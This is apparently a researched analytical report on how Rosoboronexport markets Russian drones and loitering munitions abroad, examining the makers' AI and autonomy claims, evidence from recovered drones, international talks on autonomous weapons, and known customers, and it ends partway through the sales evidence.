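# Rosoboronexport's foreign marketing of Russian drones and AI-enabled weapons

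## What is Rosoboronexport, and how does it promote drones at arms fairs?

Rosoboronexport is the company through which the Russian state makes most of its foreign arms sales. A presidential decree created it in November 2000 out of two older state traders, and it now belongs to Rostec, a state corporation made up of several hundred industrial firms. The company describes itself as Russia's only state agency for exporting the full range of military goods, and says it accounts for over 85% of the country's arms exports and works with more than 700 enterprises (Al Defaiya, *Rosoboronexport Showcases Russian Drones at UMEX 2022*, 2022). Defense News (2026) gives the same export share without naming a source. Most of the company's public claims about sales come from its director general, Alexander Mikheev.

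Rosoboronexport promotes drones that other firms make. A drone, or UAV, is an uncrewed aircraft that flies by remote control, a stored programme or both. A loitering munition, which the press often calls a kamikaze drone, is a drone with a built-in warhead that destroys itself when it hits its target. Many types can circle while searching for a target. Russian makers usually mark the model cleared for export with the letter E, as in Lancet-E. This model may differ from the one Russian troops use, which matters because Rosoboronexport relies mainly on the war in Ukraine as its sales argument.

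### From clearance to delivery

Under a 1998 law, a Russian company, such as a drone maker, may export military products only if it is at least partly state-owned and has the president's authorisation, according to a legal guide published by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Some makers have this right. Parliament expanded the list of permitted exporters in 2016. A senior official at the Federal Service for Military-Technical Cooperation (FSMTC), the government body that oversees arms exports, described the matter as "primarily a question of component parts and after-sales services", according to Interfax's *List of entities permitted to export military products to be expanded* (2016).

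The KUB, a small loitering munition, went through the usual steps before export. According to the trade site Army Recognition, ZALA Aero developed it and it passed state tests in November 2021. It then received export permits. DroneXL (2022) reported that by the end of January 2022, the Kalashnikov group was announcing that it would promote the weapon with Rosoboronexport. They would do so at international exhibitions and in intergovernmental commissions, the standing bodies in which Russia and a partner state discuss trade.

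An interested foreign government submits a request. A September 2005 decree governs how officials consider these requests and agree on draft decisions, according to Russia's report to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The president, the government or the FSMTC makes the decision. Russia's 2014 national report to the United Nations lists the same three for small arms. Rosoboronexport negotiates and signs the contract, and the manufacturer builds the weapons in Russia or partly in the buyer's country, which the trade calls localisation.

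A drone can be displayed at an arms fair well before it has an export permit, so its presence there is weak evidence that anyone could buy it at the time. Kalashnikov showed the KUB in Abu Dhabi in February 2019, almost three years before it was cleared for export. Rosoboronexport launched the Lancet-E at a forum near Moscow in August 2024 and took it to Abu Dhabi in February 2025, but the maker did not announce export permits until February 2026. Those permits may cover only the upgraded system, since the Lancet-E had changed considerably by then.

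The Lancet-E probably still goes abroad through Rosoboronexport, because the export clearance announced in February 2026 was for the product. ZALA would need a separate authorisation to conduct foreign arms trade itself. Neither of two reports on the announcement mentions one, so the company's own right to export is unproven. TASS's *Lancet-E strike system authorized for exports* (2026) quotes ZALA as saying that "the system received official permits". The Russian news site www1.ru (2026), relaying an interview with TASS, the state news agency, wrote that ZALA "has received official permission to export" the Lancet-E, which could be misread to mean that the firm can now trade on its own account.

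### Which of the drones are Rostec's

Several of the best-known drones on Rosoboronexport's stand are probably not Rostec products, even though Rosoboronexport is part of Rostec.

| Maker | What it offers abroad | Place in Rostec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalashnikov | KUB family, Karakurt, Goliath, Rus-PE | Part of Rostec |
| ZALA | Lancet-E with its Z-16E reconnaissance drone | Through Kalashnikov in 2021; less clear now |
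| Special Technology Center | Orlan-10E, Orlan-30 | No sign that it belongs |
| Kronshtadt | Orion-E | A group of its own |
| Almaz-Antey | Air-defence systems | Separate corporation |

Rostec lists Kalashnikov among its companies, and *Kalashnikov unveils 'suicide drone' at IDEX 2019 expo* (2019), in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, names Rostec as Kalashnikov's owner. Neither source gives the size of the stake, and Rostec may not hold all the shares.

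It is unclear whether ZALA still belongs to Rostec's Kalashnikov Group. Novichkov (2021), in *Army 2021*, written for the defence publisher Janes, called it a Kalashnikov subsidiary, and www1.ru still described it as part of Kalashnikov in February 2026. But Rostec's *Rosoboronexport to Showcase Russian Drones at UMEX 2026 in Abu Dhabi* (2026) credits the KUB to Kalashnikov and the Lancet-E to ZALA Aero, without mentioning a tie between the two companies. ZALA developed the first KUB, whereas Rostec's *Kalashnikov will First Showcase the Advanced Strike KUBs in Abu Dhabi* (2025) presents its successor as a joint project of Kalashnikov and Izhevsk Unmanned Systems. This would be consistent with a split between ZALA and Kalashnikov, but does not prove one.

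The evidence for the next two makers in the table comes mostly from how others list them. In *Army 2021*, Fediushko and Novichkov (2021) attach Rostec's name to several of its subsidiaries, then name the Kronshtadt group without it. The FSMTC's list of exhibitors for a 2026 fair, which www1.ru (2026) published, places Special Technology Center after the big holdings, as a separate company. Almaz-Antey is the clearest case, because Rostec's *At Dubai Airshow 2025, Rosoboronexport will Showcase a Record Number* (2025) lists Rostec's own holdings first and Almaz-Antey separately.

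### The fairs since 2019

An unarmed version of the Orion, a large long-endurance drone, received export clearance in 2017, but AIN's *Armed Orion-E MALE UCAV Debuts in Dubai* (2021) judged that Russia's marketing of armed drones "started slowly" while other exporters took the lead.

The first loitering munition in the campaign was the KUB, unveiled in February 2019 at IDEX, a large arms fair held in Abu Dhabi every two years. Rostec (2019) promoted it as one of Kalashnikov's "new intellectual weapons". A report in Military & Aerospace Electronics (18 February 2019) independently confirms the unveiling.

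By 2021 Rosoboronexport was exhibiting regularly at arms fairs. Mikheev counted ten exhibitions abroad and seven in Russia that year, along with web exhibitions and remote negotiations, according to Military Africa. The main domestic event was the Army forum at Kubinka, near Moscow. Russian Aviation's *Rosoboronexport processing requests for Orlan-10E and Orion-E drones* (2021) reported that at the August 2021 forum he spoke of requests from more than twenty countries for the Orlan-10E reconnaissance drone and about ten for the Orion-E. These requests did not commit the countries to buy. ZALA showed a mock-up of a naval KUB at the same forum, and in November an armed Orion-E appeared at the Dubai Airshow.

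The range then changed little for two years. In February 2022, Rosoboronexport promoted the Orlan-10E, Orion-E and KUB-E at UMEX, Abu Dhabi's fair for unmanned systems, which closed the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A year later, at IDEX 2023, it promoted the same drones and the Orlan-30. TASS's *Russian reconnaissance and strike multicopters offered for export* (2023) reports that Mikheev promised multicopters, drones with several rotors, for later. Rostec (2024) described the Supercam S350, a reconnaissance drone, as a Middle East premiere at the World Defense Show in Riyadh in early 2024. Drones were also still shown in Russia at the Army forums of 2023 and 2024, and the Lancet-E entered the export market at the 2024 forum.

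That was the last Army forum on record. In July 2025 the organisers postponed that summer's edition to an unspecified date, according to TASS's *Russia's Army-2025 event rescheduled for a later time* (2025). Three weeks later, Defensemirror.com's *Russia's Army-2025 Exhibition Canceled for First Time since Launch in 2015* (2025) found that the venue had dropped the forum from its calendar without notice, and cited defence-industry sources who said it had been cancelled. The defence ministry gave no reason. The headline of *Ukrainian Drones Reach Deep* (2025), from the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, points to the drone threat, which is plausible but is the outlet's inference. The article also relays a suggestion in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that the forum might still go ahead behind closed doors.

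*Rosoboronexport's International Arms Sales Status Uncertain*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation published in September 2026, lists no Army forum in its calendar for that year (Daly, 2026). The domestic events it lists are a new International Security Forum in Moscow in May, to which the organisers invited more than 180 delegations, and a naval show at Kronstadt in June. Rosoboronexport exhibited at both. Nobody seems to have called either event a replacement for the Army forum, but together they gave the company the domestic audience it had lost.

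Rosoboronexport stepped up its marketing abroad. At the Dubai Airshow in November 2025, it announced a pavilion of 1,000 square metres and more than 850 products, including the Orlans, the Lancet-E and a new KUB. AIN (2025), reporting from the show, also noted the Forpost-RE, an armed drone built on an Israeli airframe, and Supercam models that their maker had adapted to hot climates. Rosoboronexport's 2026 shows included UMEX in January, the World Defense Show in February and Defence Services Asia in Kuala Lumpur in April. Mandal (2026) reports in *DSA 2026* that a Rosoboronexport representative in Kuala Lumpur told Janes the Rus-PE, a loitering munition launched from a container, was being offered to Asia-Pacific countries. ZALA took the Lancet-E to the El Alamein air show in Egypt in September.

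### IDEX 2025 up close

Rosoboronexport's detailed plan for IDEX 2025 gives a fair idea of how much room drones get at a general arms fair (Rosoboronexport, 2025). The Russian exhibit covered almost 1,000 square metres of the Abu Dhabi exhibition centre and included more than 40 manufacturers. A T-90MS tank stood in the middle of Rosoboronexport's own booth. Rosoboronexport and the manufacturers also displayed the Pantsir-SMD-E air-defence system, Kornet anti-tank missiles, a turret for armoured vehicles, and rifles.

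Drones were one segment of Rosoboronexport's display at IDEX 2025. It expected two new KUB models to draw the most attention and showed the Lancet-E beside them. Kalra (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, confirms for Janes that Kalashnikov revealed the new KUB at the fair, and reports Kalashnikov's statement that Russian forces already had it in service.

The programme had three public presentations, held at one o'clock on successive days, first on the tank, then on precision weapons for the battlefield, and then on the Pantsir. Judging by their titles, none was about the drones on offer, though the second may well have covered loitering munitions. The third title mentioned UAVs only as targets for the Pantsir's new missiles. Drones appear repeatedly in the plan as a threat. The tank's selling points include protection against strike drones and jamming equipment, and this version of the Pantsir is designed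 specifically to shoot drones down cheaply. Rosoboronexport had also offered anti-drone equipment alongside drones at UMEX in 2022. Its talks with visiting delegations, which it calls its business programme, take place out of public view.

### What was new at UMEX 2026

Rosoboronexport promoted drones at UMEX before 2026, so the claim in Rostec's UMEX 2026 headline that it is showing them there "for the First Time" is wrong as it stands. Daly repeats the claim. Rostec's *Rosoboronexport to Showcase Russian Drones at UMEX 2022* (2022) announced a delegation to that year's fair. Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Offers to Organize Production and Service of Russian UAVs abroad* (2024) announced another for the next edition, with presentations and an offer to build drones in the customer's country. Naval Technology (2024), a trade publication, also reported that the company was at that fair.

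According to the more exact text under the 2026 headline, Rosoboronexport was for the first time organising a "single Russian exhibit", meaning a national pavilion for Russian firms, at UMEX. The phrase has caused some confusion, since Al Defaiya's *Rosoboronexport Debuts at UMEX 2026 with Single Exhibit* (2026) can be read as describing a stand with one item. The FSMTC reported 211 exhibits on 364 square metres. This time the public presentation, on 21 January, was about drones and loitering munitions.

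### The two sales arguments

Rosoboronexport regularly claims that its weapons have been proven in battle. It said this of every item it showed at IDEX 2025 and of most items it showed in Dubai that November. In September 2026, Mikheev said that over 90% of the items Rosoboronexport had contracted in 2026 had been used in combat against modern Western equipment, and that their performance had weighed heavily in customers' decisions. *В "Рособоронэкспорте" рассказали, что влияет на заключение контрактов* (2026), from the state news agency RIA Novosti, reported the statement but did not list the weapons or quote any customers.

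The figure may well be accurate, but it is of little use to a buyer of drones. It covers all weapons, from aircraft to ammunition, and a weapon that took part in a battle would count even if it often failed. Rostec gives a more direct measure of performance for the Lancet-E, more than 4,000 disabled military vehicles, but attributes this to unnamed "open sources and military analysts". The record of a Russian army model also does not necessarily apply to the export version.

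Combat can also put buyers off. Defense News points out that losses of Russian-made equipment in Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran may have raised doubts among potential customers. The headline of Lenta.ru's report on the pitch at El Alamein, *Используемый в Африке «Ланцет» представили в Египте* (2026), also calls for caution. It describes the Lancet as "used in Africa", but according to ZALA's own message, the users are the Russian defence ministry's Africa Corps. Their use of the drone is some evidence that it works in heat, but doesn't show that it has an African customer.

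The other argument is that demand is about to grow rapidly. At UMEX 2026 Mikheev forecast that by 2030 demand would grow by 120% for drones, to 2.2 times the starting level, and by 400% for loitering munitions, to five times. He called these "our projections" but gave no base year or method, and did not say whether he was counting aircraft or money. The base year makes a large difference, because a fivefold rise by 2030 requires growth of about 38% a year from 2025 but about 22% a year from 2022. Daly quotes the forecast but adds no basis for it, so the forecast can't be checked.

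The forecast also covers the whole world market and does not include an estimate of how much of the new demand would go to Russia. Mikheev was less optimistic about Russia's prospects in Dubai in 2021, when he told AIN that the market for armed drones was already crowded and "highly competitive", with Chinese models among the rivals.

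## What do the weapons on offer do, and what is the advertised AI?

Most of the weapons that Rosoboronexport advertises as using AI are loitering munitions, and an attack with one involves five tasks. The munition has to navigate to the area. A person or a program has to detect an object there, such as a warm shape beside a road, and identify it, for example as a howitzer and not a tractor. The munition has to track the object until impact, even if it moves. A person or a program also has to choose to attack. Sellers use "AI" and "autonomous" for any of these tasks, and they are usually vaguest about the choice to attack.

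Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, tracks targets without identifying them, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The operator picks a target on the video feed. Onboard software then follows that moving, contrasting shape, without working out whether it is a tank or a truck, and completes the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link.

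"Automatic" is also ambiguous. Zysk explains in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* that Russian military writers distinguish "automation", which covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, from "intellectualization", which involves machine learning. A Russian firm can therefore correctly call a guidance system automatic even if it contains nothing that most people would call AI.

### The products and their claims

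The Lancet-E is a reconnaissance-strike system in which a drone finds the target and a munition attacks it. The Z-16E reconnaissance drone can fly for three and a half hours and send data over 50 km. The crew then launches either the larger Item 51E munition or the smaller Item 52E. *Dubai Airshow 2025* (Novichkov, 2025) reports that ZALA has given the Z-16E vision algorithms that detect, identify and track targets in real time. A Rosoboronexport representative also told Mandal that the Z-16E has AI-based detection and tracking, but neither account attributes AI to the munitions.

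A person steers the Lancet-E munition. Rosoboronexport played videos of the procedure at a show in Baku, and *ADEX 2024* (Novichkov, 2024) describes it. The Z-16E finds and designates the target, and the operator at the ground station guides the munition towards it, then corrects its flight in the last stretch using a camera in its nose. This description predates the 2025 upgrade, but nothing in the later accounts suggests that the operator's role has changed.

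The KUB-2-2E works with the Skat-350M, a reconnaissance drone that sends it target coordinates. In 2025, Kalra reported only that the KUB struck satellite-navigation coordinates set in advance, which is automated navigation. By January 2026, Rostec was advertising an "automatic guidance system". Army Recognition's *Russia Reveals New KUB-2-2E Loitering Munition for Precision Stand-Off Strikes* (2026) lists an optical mode that doesn't need satellite navigation, and www1.ru's *Updated Kub-2-2E kamikaze drone presented at exhibition in Abu Dhabi* (2026) attributes autonomous guidance to "an AI algorithm". Khomenko's *Russia Shows Off AI-Enabled KUB-2-2E Attack Drone for Export* (2026), written for the Ukrainian state-backed outlet United24 Media, adds a manual mode with a live camera feed and infers the use of AI from the optical mode. That inference is reasonable for tracking, but as Molniya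 shows, a drone can track a target without identifying it. The KUB-2-2E has a crew of three, and none of these sources reports whether the crew must approve a target in the automatic mode.

The AI claim for the Kub-10ME, a longer-range munition, came late. Rostec's February release, *Kalashnikov Created Russia’s First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026), describes electro-optical guidance against moving targets and does not mention AI. In *Kub-10ME*, Cranny-Evans (2026) found no sign of autonomy in that release and concluded that the link to the operator was still vulnerable to jamming. *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, told TASS in August that the weapon had an AI-supported homing seeker. Kalashnikov may have added a feature since February, or it may have relabelled its existing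 guidance.

Lushnikov also said that the Kub-10ME would soon reach the front, which suggests that it had no combat record yet. Kohanets, also writing for United24 Media, had found no public images of production models or of combat use (*Russia's New Tactical KUB-10ME Drone Raises Questions*). Rozouvan says it is unclear whether the munition needs the Skat-350M as a radio relay to hit targets more than 100 km away. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the Skat's own range at up to 100 km.

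Rosoboronexport makes its strongest AI claim for the RUS-PE, a container-launched weapon small enough for one soldier to carry and fire. Valpolini (2026), in *WDS 2026*, gives its main specifications after speaking to Kalashnikov's representatives in Riyadh.

Rosoboronexport offers Almaz-Antey's Garpia-A1E for attacks on fixed targets at specified coordinates, according to StratPost's *Russia Begins Garpia-A1E Export Push*. People choose the target before launch, and navigation is the only one of the five tasks that the weapon needs to perform in flight. Mikheev gives its circular error probable as no more than 4 metres, meaning that at least half of the munitions should land within 4 metres of the aim point. A weapon of this kind can do great damage at long range without AI, but it can't follow a target that has moved.

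| Weapon | Range | Warhead | Flight time | Tasks claimed for AI or automation | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lancet-E, Item 51E | 45 km | 5 kg | 50 min | Detection, identification and tracking by the Z-16E | Mandal, Novichkov |
| Lancet-E, Item 52E | 35 km | 3 kg | 30 min | As for Item 51E | Mandal, Novichkov |
| KUB-2-2E | Over 40 km | 4.6 kg | Over 25 min | Navigation and guidance, probably including tracking | Army Recognition |
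| RUS-PE | About 40 km | 1 or 2 kg | 30 min | Detection and identification, with an "autonomous" mode | Valpolini |
| Kub-10ME | Over 100 km | About 10 kg | Up to 100 min | A seeker with AI support, task not stated | Rozouvan, Kohanets |
| Garpia-A1E | At least 1,000 km | Over 50 kg | At least 6 hours | Navigation to fixed coordinates, no AI claimed | StratPost |

All these figures come from the makers or from Rosoboronexport.

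Crews use the Orlan-10E and the Supercam S350 to find targets for other weapons. In Riyadh, Rosoboronexport paired the Supercam with the Sarma rocket launcher. In its announcement, the company described the drone's role as reconnaissance and target designation and did not claim that it uses AI.

Rosoboronexport also offers an AI assistant for the pilot of the Su-57 fighter. In *LIMA 2025*, Kadidal (2025) reports that a Rosoboronexport official told Janes the system gives the pilot tips in particular situations. The official would not comment on tests of the system. A source at the aircraft's maker said that it takes over routine work, such as flying between waypoints and managing the aircraft's systems, and that the release of weapons "remains with the human pilot". Of all the products in the range, this one has the clearest statement about who decides to attack.

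### What "autonomous" means for the RUS-PE

Rostec's *Rosoboronexport to Hold World Premieres for Russia’s Latest Weapons* (2026) states that the RUS-PE has a seeker, the sensor and processor in its nose, "enabling its fully autonomous employment", and that AI algorithms detect and identify targets. Kalashnikov makes the same claim for stationary and moving targets in TASS's *New Russian kamikaze drone uses AI to identify targets* (2026), and lists autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes. The sellers explicitly claim two of the five tasks. They almost certainly mean to claim tracking too, because a munition can't home in on a moving vehicle without it. They don't say who decides to attack.

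"Autonomous" may just mean standalone. In TASS's *Rus-PE munition can be integrated into fire control systems* (2026), Mikheev speaks of use "in autonomous conditions" and of a single operator who can carry and fire the weapon. He may only have meant that the soldier needs no separate reconnaissance drone or vehicle. Army Recognition's *WDS 2026* (2026) interprets his remarks partly this way, calling the RUS-PE "self-contained". But this reading doesn't explain Kalashnikov's list of modes, which contrasts autonomous with manual.

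The word could also mean that the operator selects an object on the screen and the munition flies the rest of the attack alone. This reading fits the claims about the seeker, though it sounds more like the semi-autonomous mode.

Alternatively, the operator could set only an area, leaving the munition to search it, identify something as a target and attack. Army Recognition writes that the operator can designate "an area or a specific object". If the operator gives only an area, the software has to select the object. By the published figures, a 40 km flight at 140 km/h takes about 17 of the 30 minutes available, which leaves about 13 minutes for searching, or more if the area is closer.

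This last reading probably fits the fully autonomous mode best, but even if it is right, a person may still have to approve the attack. Valpolini reports that the console "allows the operator to remain in the loop and confirm the target", which does not necessarily mean that the operator must confirm it.

The Rosoboronexport representative whom Mandal interviewed for Janes also left the matter unclear, describing a "dual guidance system" and saying that one soldier could fire the munition and operate its fire-control system. "Dual" probably refers to the seeker's two optical channels, since the weapon has day and night cameras, but it could also mean automatic homing alongside control by the operator. A company spokesman quoted by the Bulgarian news site Fakti mentions the two channels and the automatic and semi-automatic modes together, which fits either reading. A crew of one is compatible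 with every reading of "autonomous".

The sellers have published temperature and wind limits for the RUS-PE, but the announcements and interviews cited here omit much that a buyer would need to know. They do not give an error rate for its seeker, describe the conditions in which Kalashnikov tested it or list the types of target it can identify. They also do not explain what the munition does if it loses contact with the operator or finds no target.

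Error rates matter because civilian objects usually far outnumber military ones, so a seeker that seems accurate can still flag many civilian objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker correctly flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In an area with five military and 200 civilian vehicles, it would flag an average of 4.5 military vehicles and four civilian ones. Almost half of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

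It isn't clear how much the RUS-PE has been used. Shephard Media's *World Defense Show 2026* (2026) reports that a company official in Riyadh said it was in production and in service. At the same fair, a Kalashnikov representative told Army Recognition that series production would start soon, and other representatives told Valpolini that the company was looking for a launch customer. Mikheev called the weapon an absolute world innovation, but Kohanets finds that its airframe, container and targeting logic closely resemble those of the Israeli Hero-90. Kalashnikov's narrower claim, that it is the first weapon of its kind made in Russia, is easier to defend.

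### Evidence from recovered drones

The best physical evidence concerns the Lancet. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso reviewed published images and descriptions of dismantled Lancet-3s, an earlier model that Russia has used in Ukraine. One of the drones contained a Jetson TX2, a compact Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. Faragasso explains that Russian designers could program such a module to identify potential targets and relay them to the operator, but also states that the module lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously. The hardware makes this possible, but photographs of it can't show what software it ran. Faragasso relies on a press article for the claim that Lancets can attack autonomously in groups.

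Ukrainian military intelligence reached a more modest conclusion in March 2026. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), an operator guides the Lancet in real time, while Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting with Jetson-based modules. The agency publishes such findings partly to strengthen sanctions, so it has a reason to draw attention to foreign chips. Its account of the operator's role is more credible because it has no obvious reason to understate what an enemy weapon can do.

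CSIS used the same agency's database and counted 705 AI-relevant components in recovered Russian drones, including sensors, processors and memory. One was a Jetson TX2 from a ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone. That drone appears, from its name and maker, to be closely related to the Z-16E in the Lancet-E package, so the detection and tracking claimed for the Z-16E are plausible. But CSIS notes that such parts alone don't prove that a drone operated autonomously.

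Accounts from the front suggest that AI helps in the last seconds of a Lancet attack. CSIS cites an interview with a Lancet operator who said he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. CSIS matched the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that ZALA advertises for civilian work such as inspecting energy infrastructure. The match is plausible but is based largely on the similar names.

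ZALA also says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would be a good test of automatic tracking. Ukrainian specialists who spoke to CSIS doubted that software had guided the final approach, because the flight path in the video looked manually steered. CSIS sees signs of a move towards supervised autonomy, in which AI carries out much of an attack once it has begun. But in the attack sequence it describes, people at the ground station still select the target, much as they do in Rosoboronexport's videos in Baku.

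A maker's AI claims can go well beyond what its product does, as the Orion shows. Kronshtadt promoted AI-assisted control for this large drone at the 2021 Dubai Airshow. Ukrainian specialists who later examined recovered Orions found no advanced onboard computer of the kind usually needed for in-flight AI processing, and CSIS concluded that the Orion was a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance. These findings don't disprove Kronshtadt's claims about its ground station, where the operator's software would run.

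Russia may nevertheless have used a fully autonomous weapon already. CSIS judges that the V2U attack drone is likely one. Rosoboronexport's announcements for UMEX and the World Defense Show in 2026 don't mention it. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communication link, so nobody could have approved their targets during the flight. CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route to attack vehicles and civilians. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us may then have had modems that would have let an operator intervene. TechRadar notes that Ukrainian intelligence classified the V2U as AI-enabled and that this hasn't been independently confirmed.

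The V2U therefore makes it harder to dismiss the RUS-PE claims as technically impossible, but it doesn't show that Kalashnikov has built the same functions into the RUS-PE. None of the published examinations cited here covers a recovered RUS-PE.

### Do export versions have the same functions?

These examinations concern drones that Russian forces used, not the export models. Novichkov found in 2024 that Rosoboronexport gave no details of how the Lancet-E differed from the Russian Lancet. In 2026, Rosoboronexport's representative told Mandal that the Russian army was using the upgraded domestic family and that Asia-Pacific customers were being offered export variants, but there was again no list of differences.

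The Russian and export versions of the KUB are advertised with similar functions. Kalashnikov says operators can guide the Russian KUB-2 to moving targets in manual or automatic mode, using an onboard computer "with AI elements" (www1.ru, 2025). The export KUB-2-2E also has manual and automatic modes. But Khomenko considers the full differences between the two versions unclear. They could run different software even though they have the same modes.

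Even the same software might perform differently for a foreign buyer. CSIS infers that ZALA has trained the Lancet's image recognition on many pictures of Ukrainian and Western equipment. A customer fighting other opponents in a desert or a jungle might get worse results until someone retrained the system. Kronshtadt markets a system, Mushtra-E, that lets drone users retrain recognition software on their own images. In the accounts cited here, the sellers do not mention such a service for the Lancet-E, the KUB-2-2E or the RUS-PE.

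### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats also disagree about how much control people must keep over such weapons. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, failed to launch negotiations on legal rules for autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal status open. Five days earlier, the Reuters report *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

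Russia has held this position for years. Zysk (2023) describes an official view that the loss of meaningful human control is inadmissible, and steady opposition to any binding ban. Russian officials argued that nobody could define "meaningful" without politicising the issue. In 2022 they also argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than people, because machines don't panic or seek revenge. If the RUS-PE's autonomous mode lets it attack without a person's approval, Rosoboronexport is advertising a capability that is hard to reconcile with the official view on human control. The Geneva decision does not yet require the company to tell buyers whether the mode works that way.

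## Which countries does it court, and who has bought?

Rosoboronexport concentrates on the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Defense News notes that the Western restrictions that followed the invasion of Ukraine don't directly apply there. Rosoboronexport also courts former Soviet states, some of them Russia's military allies.

### What it offers each region

Part of the pitch in the Middle East is that drones can guard borders and oil and gas sites. Before the UMEX fair in January, Rostec (2026) suggested these uses for its Lightning drones, which it describes as cheap to mass-produce. Rosoboronexport's own stand at the fair also displayed weapons, showing the KUB-2-2E and Lancet-E loitering munitions beside the reconnaissance drones. Afterwards Unmanned Systems Group, which makes the Supercam drones, told TASS (2026) that the defence ministry of a Middle Eastern country it did not name had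 shown particular interest in the S350 model.

Rosoboronexport mostly promotes loitering munitions to African governments. In September 2026, a week after ZALA showed the Lancet-E in Egypt, Rosoboronexport announced that it would take the Lancet and the RUS-PE to a fair in Pretoria, according to Lenta.ru. The drones were part of a general offer that also included a grenade launcher and a landing boat. The company has offered the same two munitions in the Asia-Pacific region, and its representative in Kuala Lumpur told Mandal that the Lancet-E now comes with thermal imaging.

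At the Baku arms fair in Azerbaijan in autumn 2026, Rosoboronexport's deputy director general, Vladimir Goncharov, said the display centred on drones, loitering munitions and defences against them. He also presented a programme for protecting infrastructure, including offshore sites and oilfields, according to *Российские «Ланцет», «Куб» и «Цитадель» представили на выставке ADEX в Баку* (2026) from the Russian military television channel Звезда. At the same fair, Unmanned Systems Group claimed foreign interest in buying its Supercam S180 drone, according to Lenta.ru's *Покупкой российского Supercam S180 заинтересовались за рубежом* (2026).

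Russia can also reach its allies through the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), which it chairs in 2026. Daly reports that President Putin wants to expand arms ties within the alliance. Unmanned Systems Group regularly flies its drones at CSTO exercises, where allied officers can watch them.

### Production and repair abroad

Rosoboronexport also offers to have its drones built or serviced in the buyer's country. A local factory can make a Russian design under licence, or the two sides can produce it together in a joint venture. Mikheev offers both kinds of production "on the customer's premises", according to GBP, a defence publication. Daly lists the Orlan-10E, Orlan-30, Orion-E and KUB family among the products covered by such cooperation, but doesn't name a country that builds any of them. He says Russia keeps control of quality and security standards.

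Rosoboronexport's most ambitious offer is to make the long-range Garpia-A1E abroad. In August 2026 Mikheev said the company was open to production in "countries friendly to Russia", but StratPost's report of his remarks doesn't list any. He claimed interest from foreign customers but named none. He also said that the manufacturer's obligations to the Russian defence ministry came first, and that output was now high enough to supply foreign buyers too. A plant abroad could reduce the competition between the Russian army and foreign buyers, but only if it made much of the weapon itself and didn't just assemble Russian parts.

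At UMEX 2026, Mikheev offered "technology cooperation" on the four main drones on display. He also mentioned a newer kind of partnership for products of what Rostec calls Russia's "people's" defence industry, probably meaning the small workshops and volunteer groups formed during the war.

In September 2026 he said that Rosoboronexport was carrying out or preparing more than 20 projects in Africa. Sputnik International's *Rosoboronexport Implementing Over 20 Joint Weapons Projects in Africa* (2026) describes them as maintenance, repair and local production of weapons in general. Some or all may not involve drones, and the figure mixes current projects with planned ones. The same problem affects Putin's figure of more than 340 joint defence projects with 14 countries.

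### Who has bought

Evidence for an arms sale can be graded in four steps. The weakest is a seller's claim that customers are interested, followed by a claim of a contract with an unnamed buyer. An announced agreement with a named buyer is stronger. A sighting of the weapon in foreign service is the strongest, because outsiders can check it and it shows that the weapon arrived.

| Drone | Customer | Evidence cited here | Date |
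| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orion-E | Ethiopia | Seen in foreign service | January 2026 |
| Orlan-10E | Myanmar | Agreement with a named buyer | January 2021 |
| Supercam S350 | Belarus | Contracts with a named buyer, announced by the maker | July 2026 |
| Orlan-10E | Kyrgyzstan | Press report of an order | October 2021 |
| Karakurt | An Indian partner | Contract claimed, only the country named | June 2026 |
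| Orlan-10E | Unnamed, over 50 drones | Sales claimed, no buyer named | November 2021 |
| Supercam S350 | Several new customers | Contracts claimed, no buyer named | July 2026 |
| Lancet-E | African and Middle Eastern states | Interest claimed, contracts expected | May 2026 |
| KUB-2E with Skat-350M | Unnamed | Interest and negotiations claimed | February 2026 |
| Garpia-A1E | Unnamed | Interest claimed | August 2026 |

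Myanmar's agreement to acquire Orlan-10E drones is the clearest of the older cases. Dominguez and Cazalet report for Janes (*Myanmar to acquire Pantsir-S1 SHORAD systems, radar stations, and Orlan-10E UASs*) that Russia's defence minister and the head of Myanmar's armed forces signed it in Naypyidaw. The agreement also covered Pantsir-S1 air-defence systems and radars. Russia's defence ministry did not disclose the number of drones, the price or the delivery dates.

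Ten months later, Mikheev said that Rosoboronexport had sold more than 50 Orlan-10Es. Defense Mirror's *Russia Sold 50 Orlan-10E Drones to International Customers* (2021) treats this as a sales figure, so it may include drones that Russia had not yet delivered. The outlet suggested Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan as "likely customers". Its own headline in October had said that Kyrgyzstan had ordered the Orlan, so it seems to have been unsure of that order.

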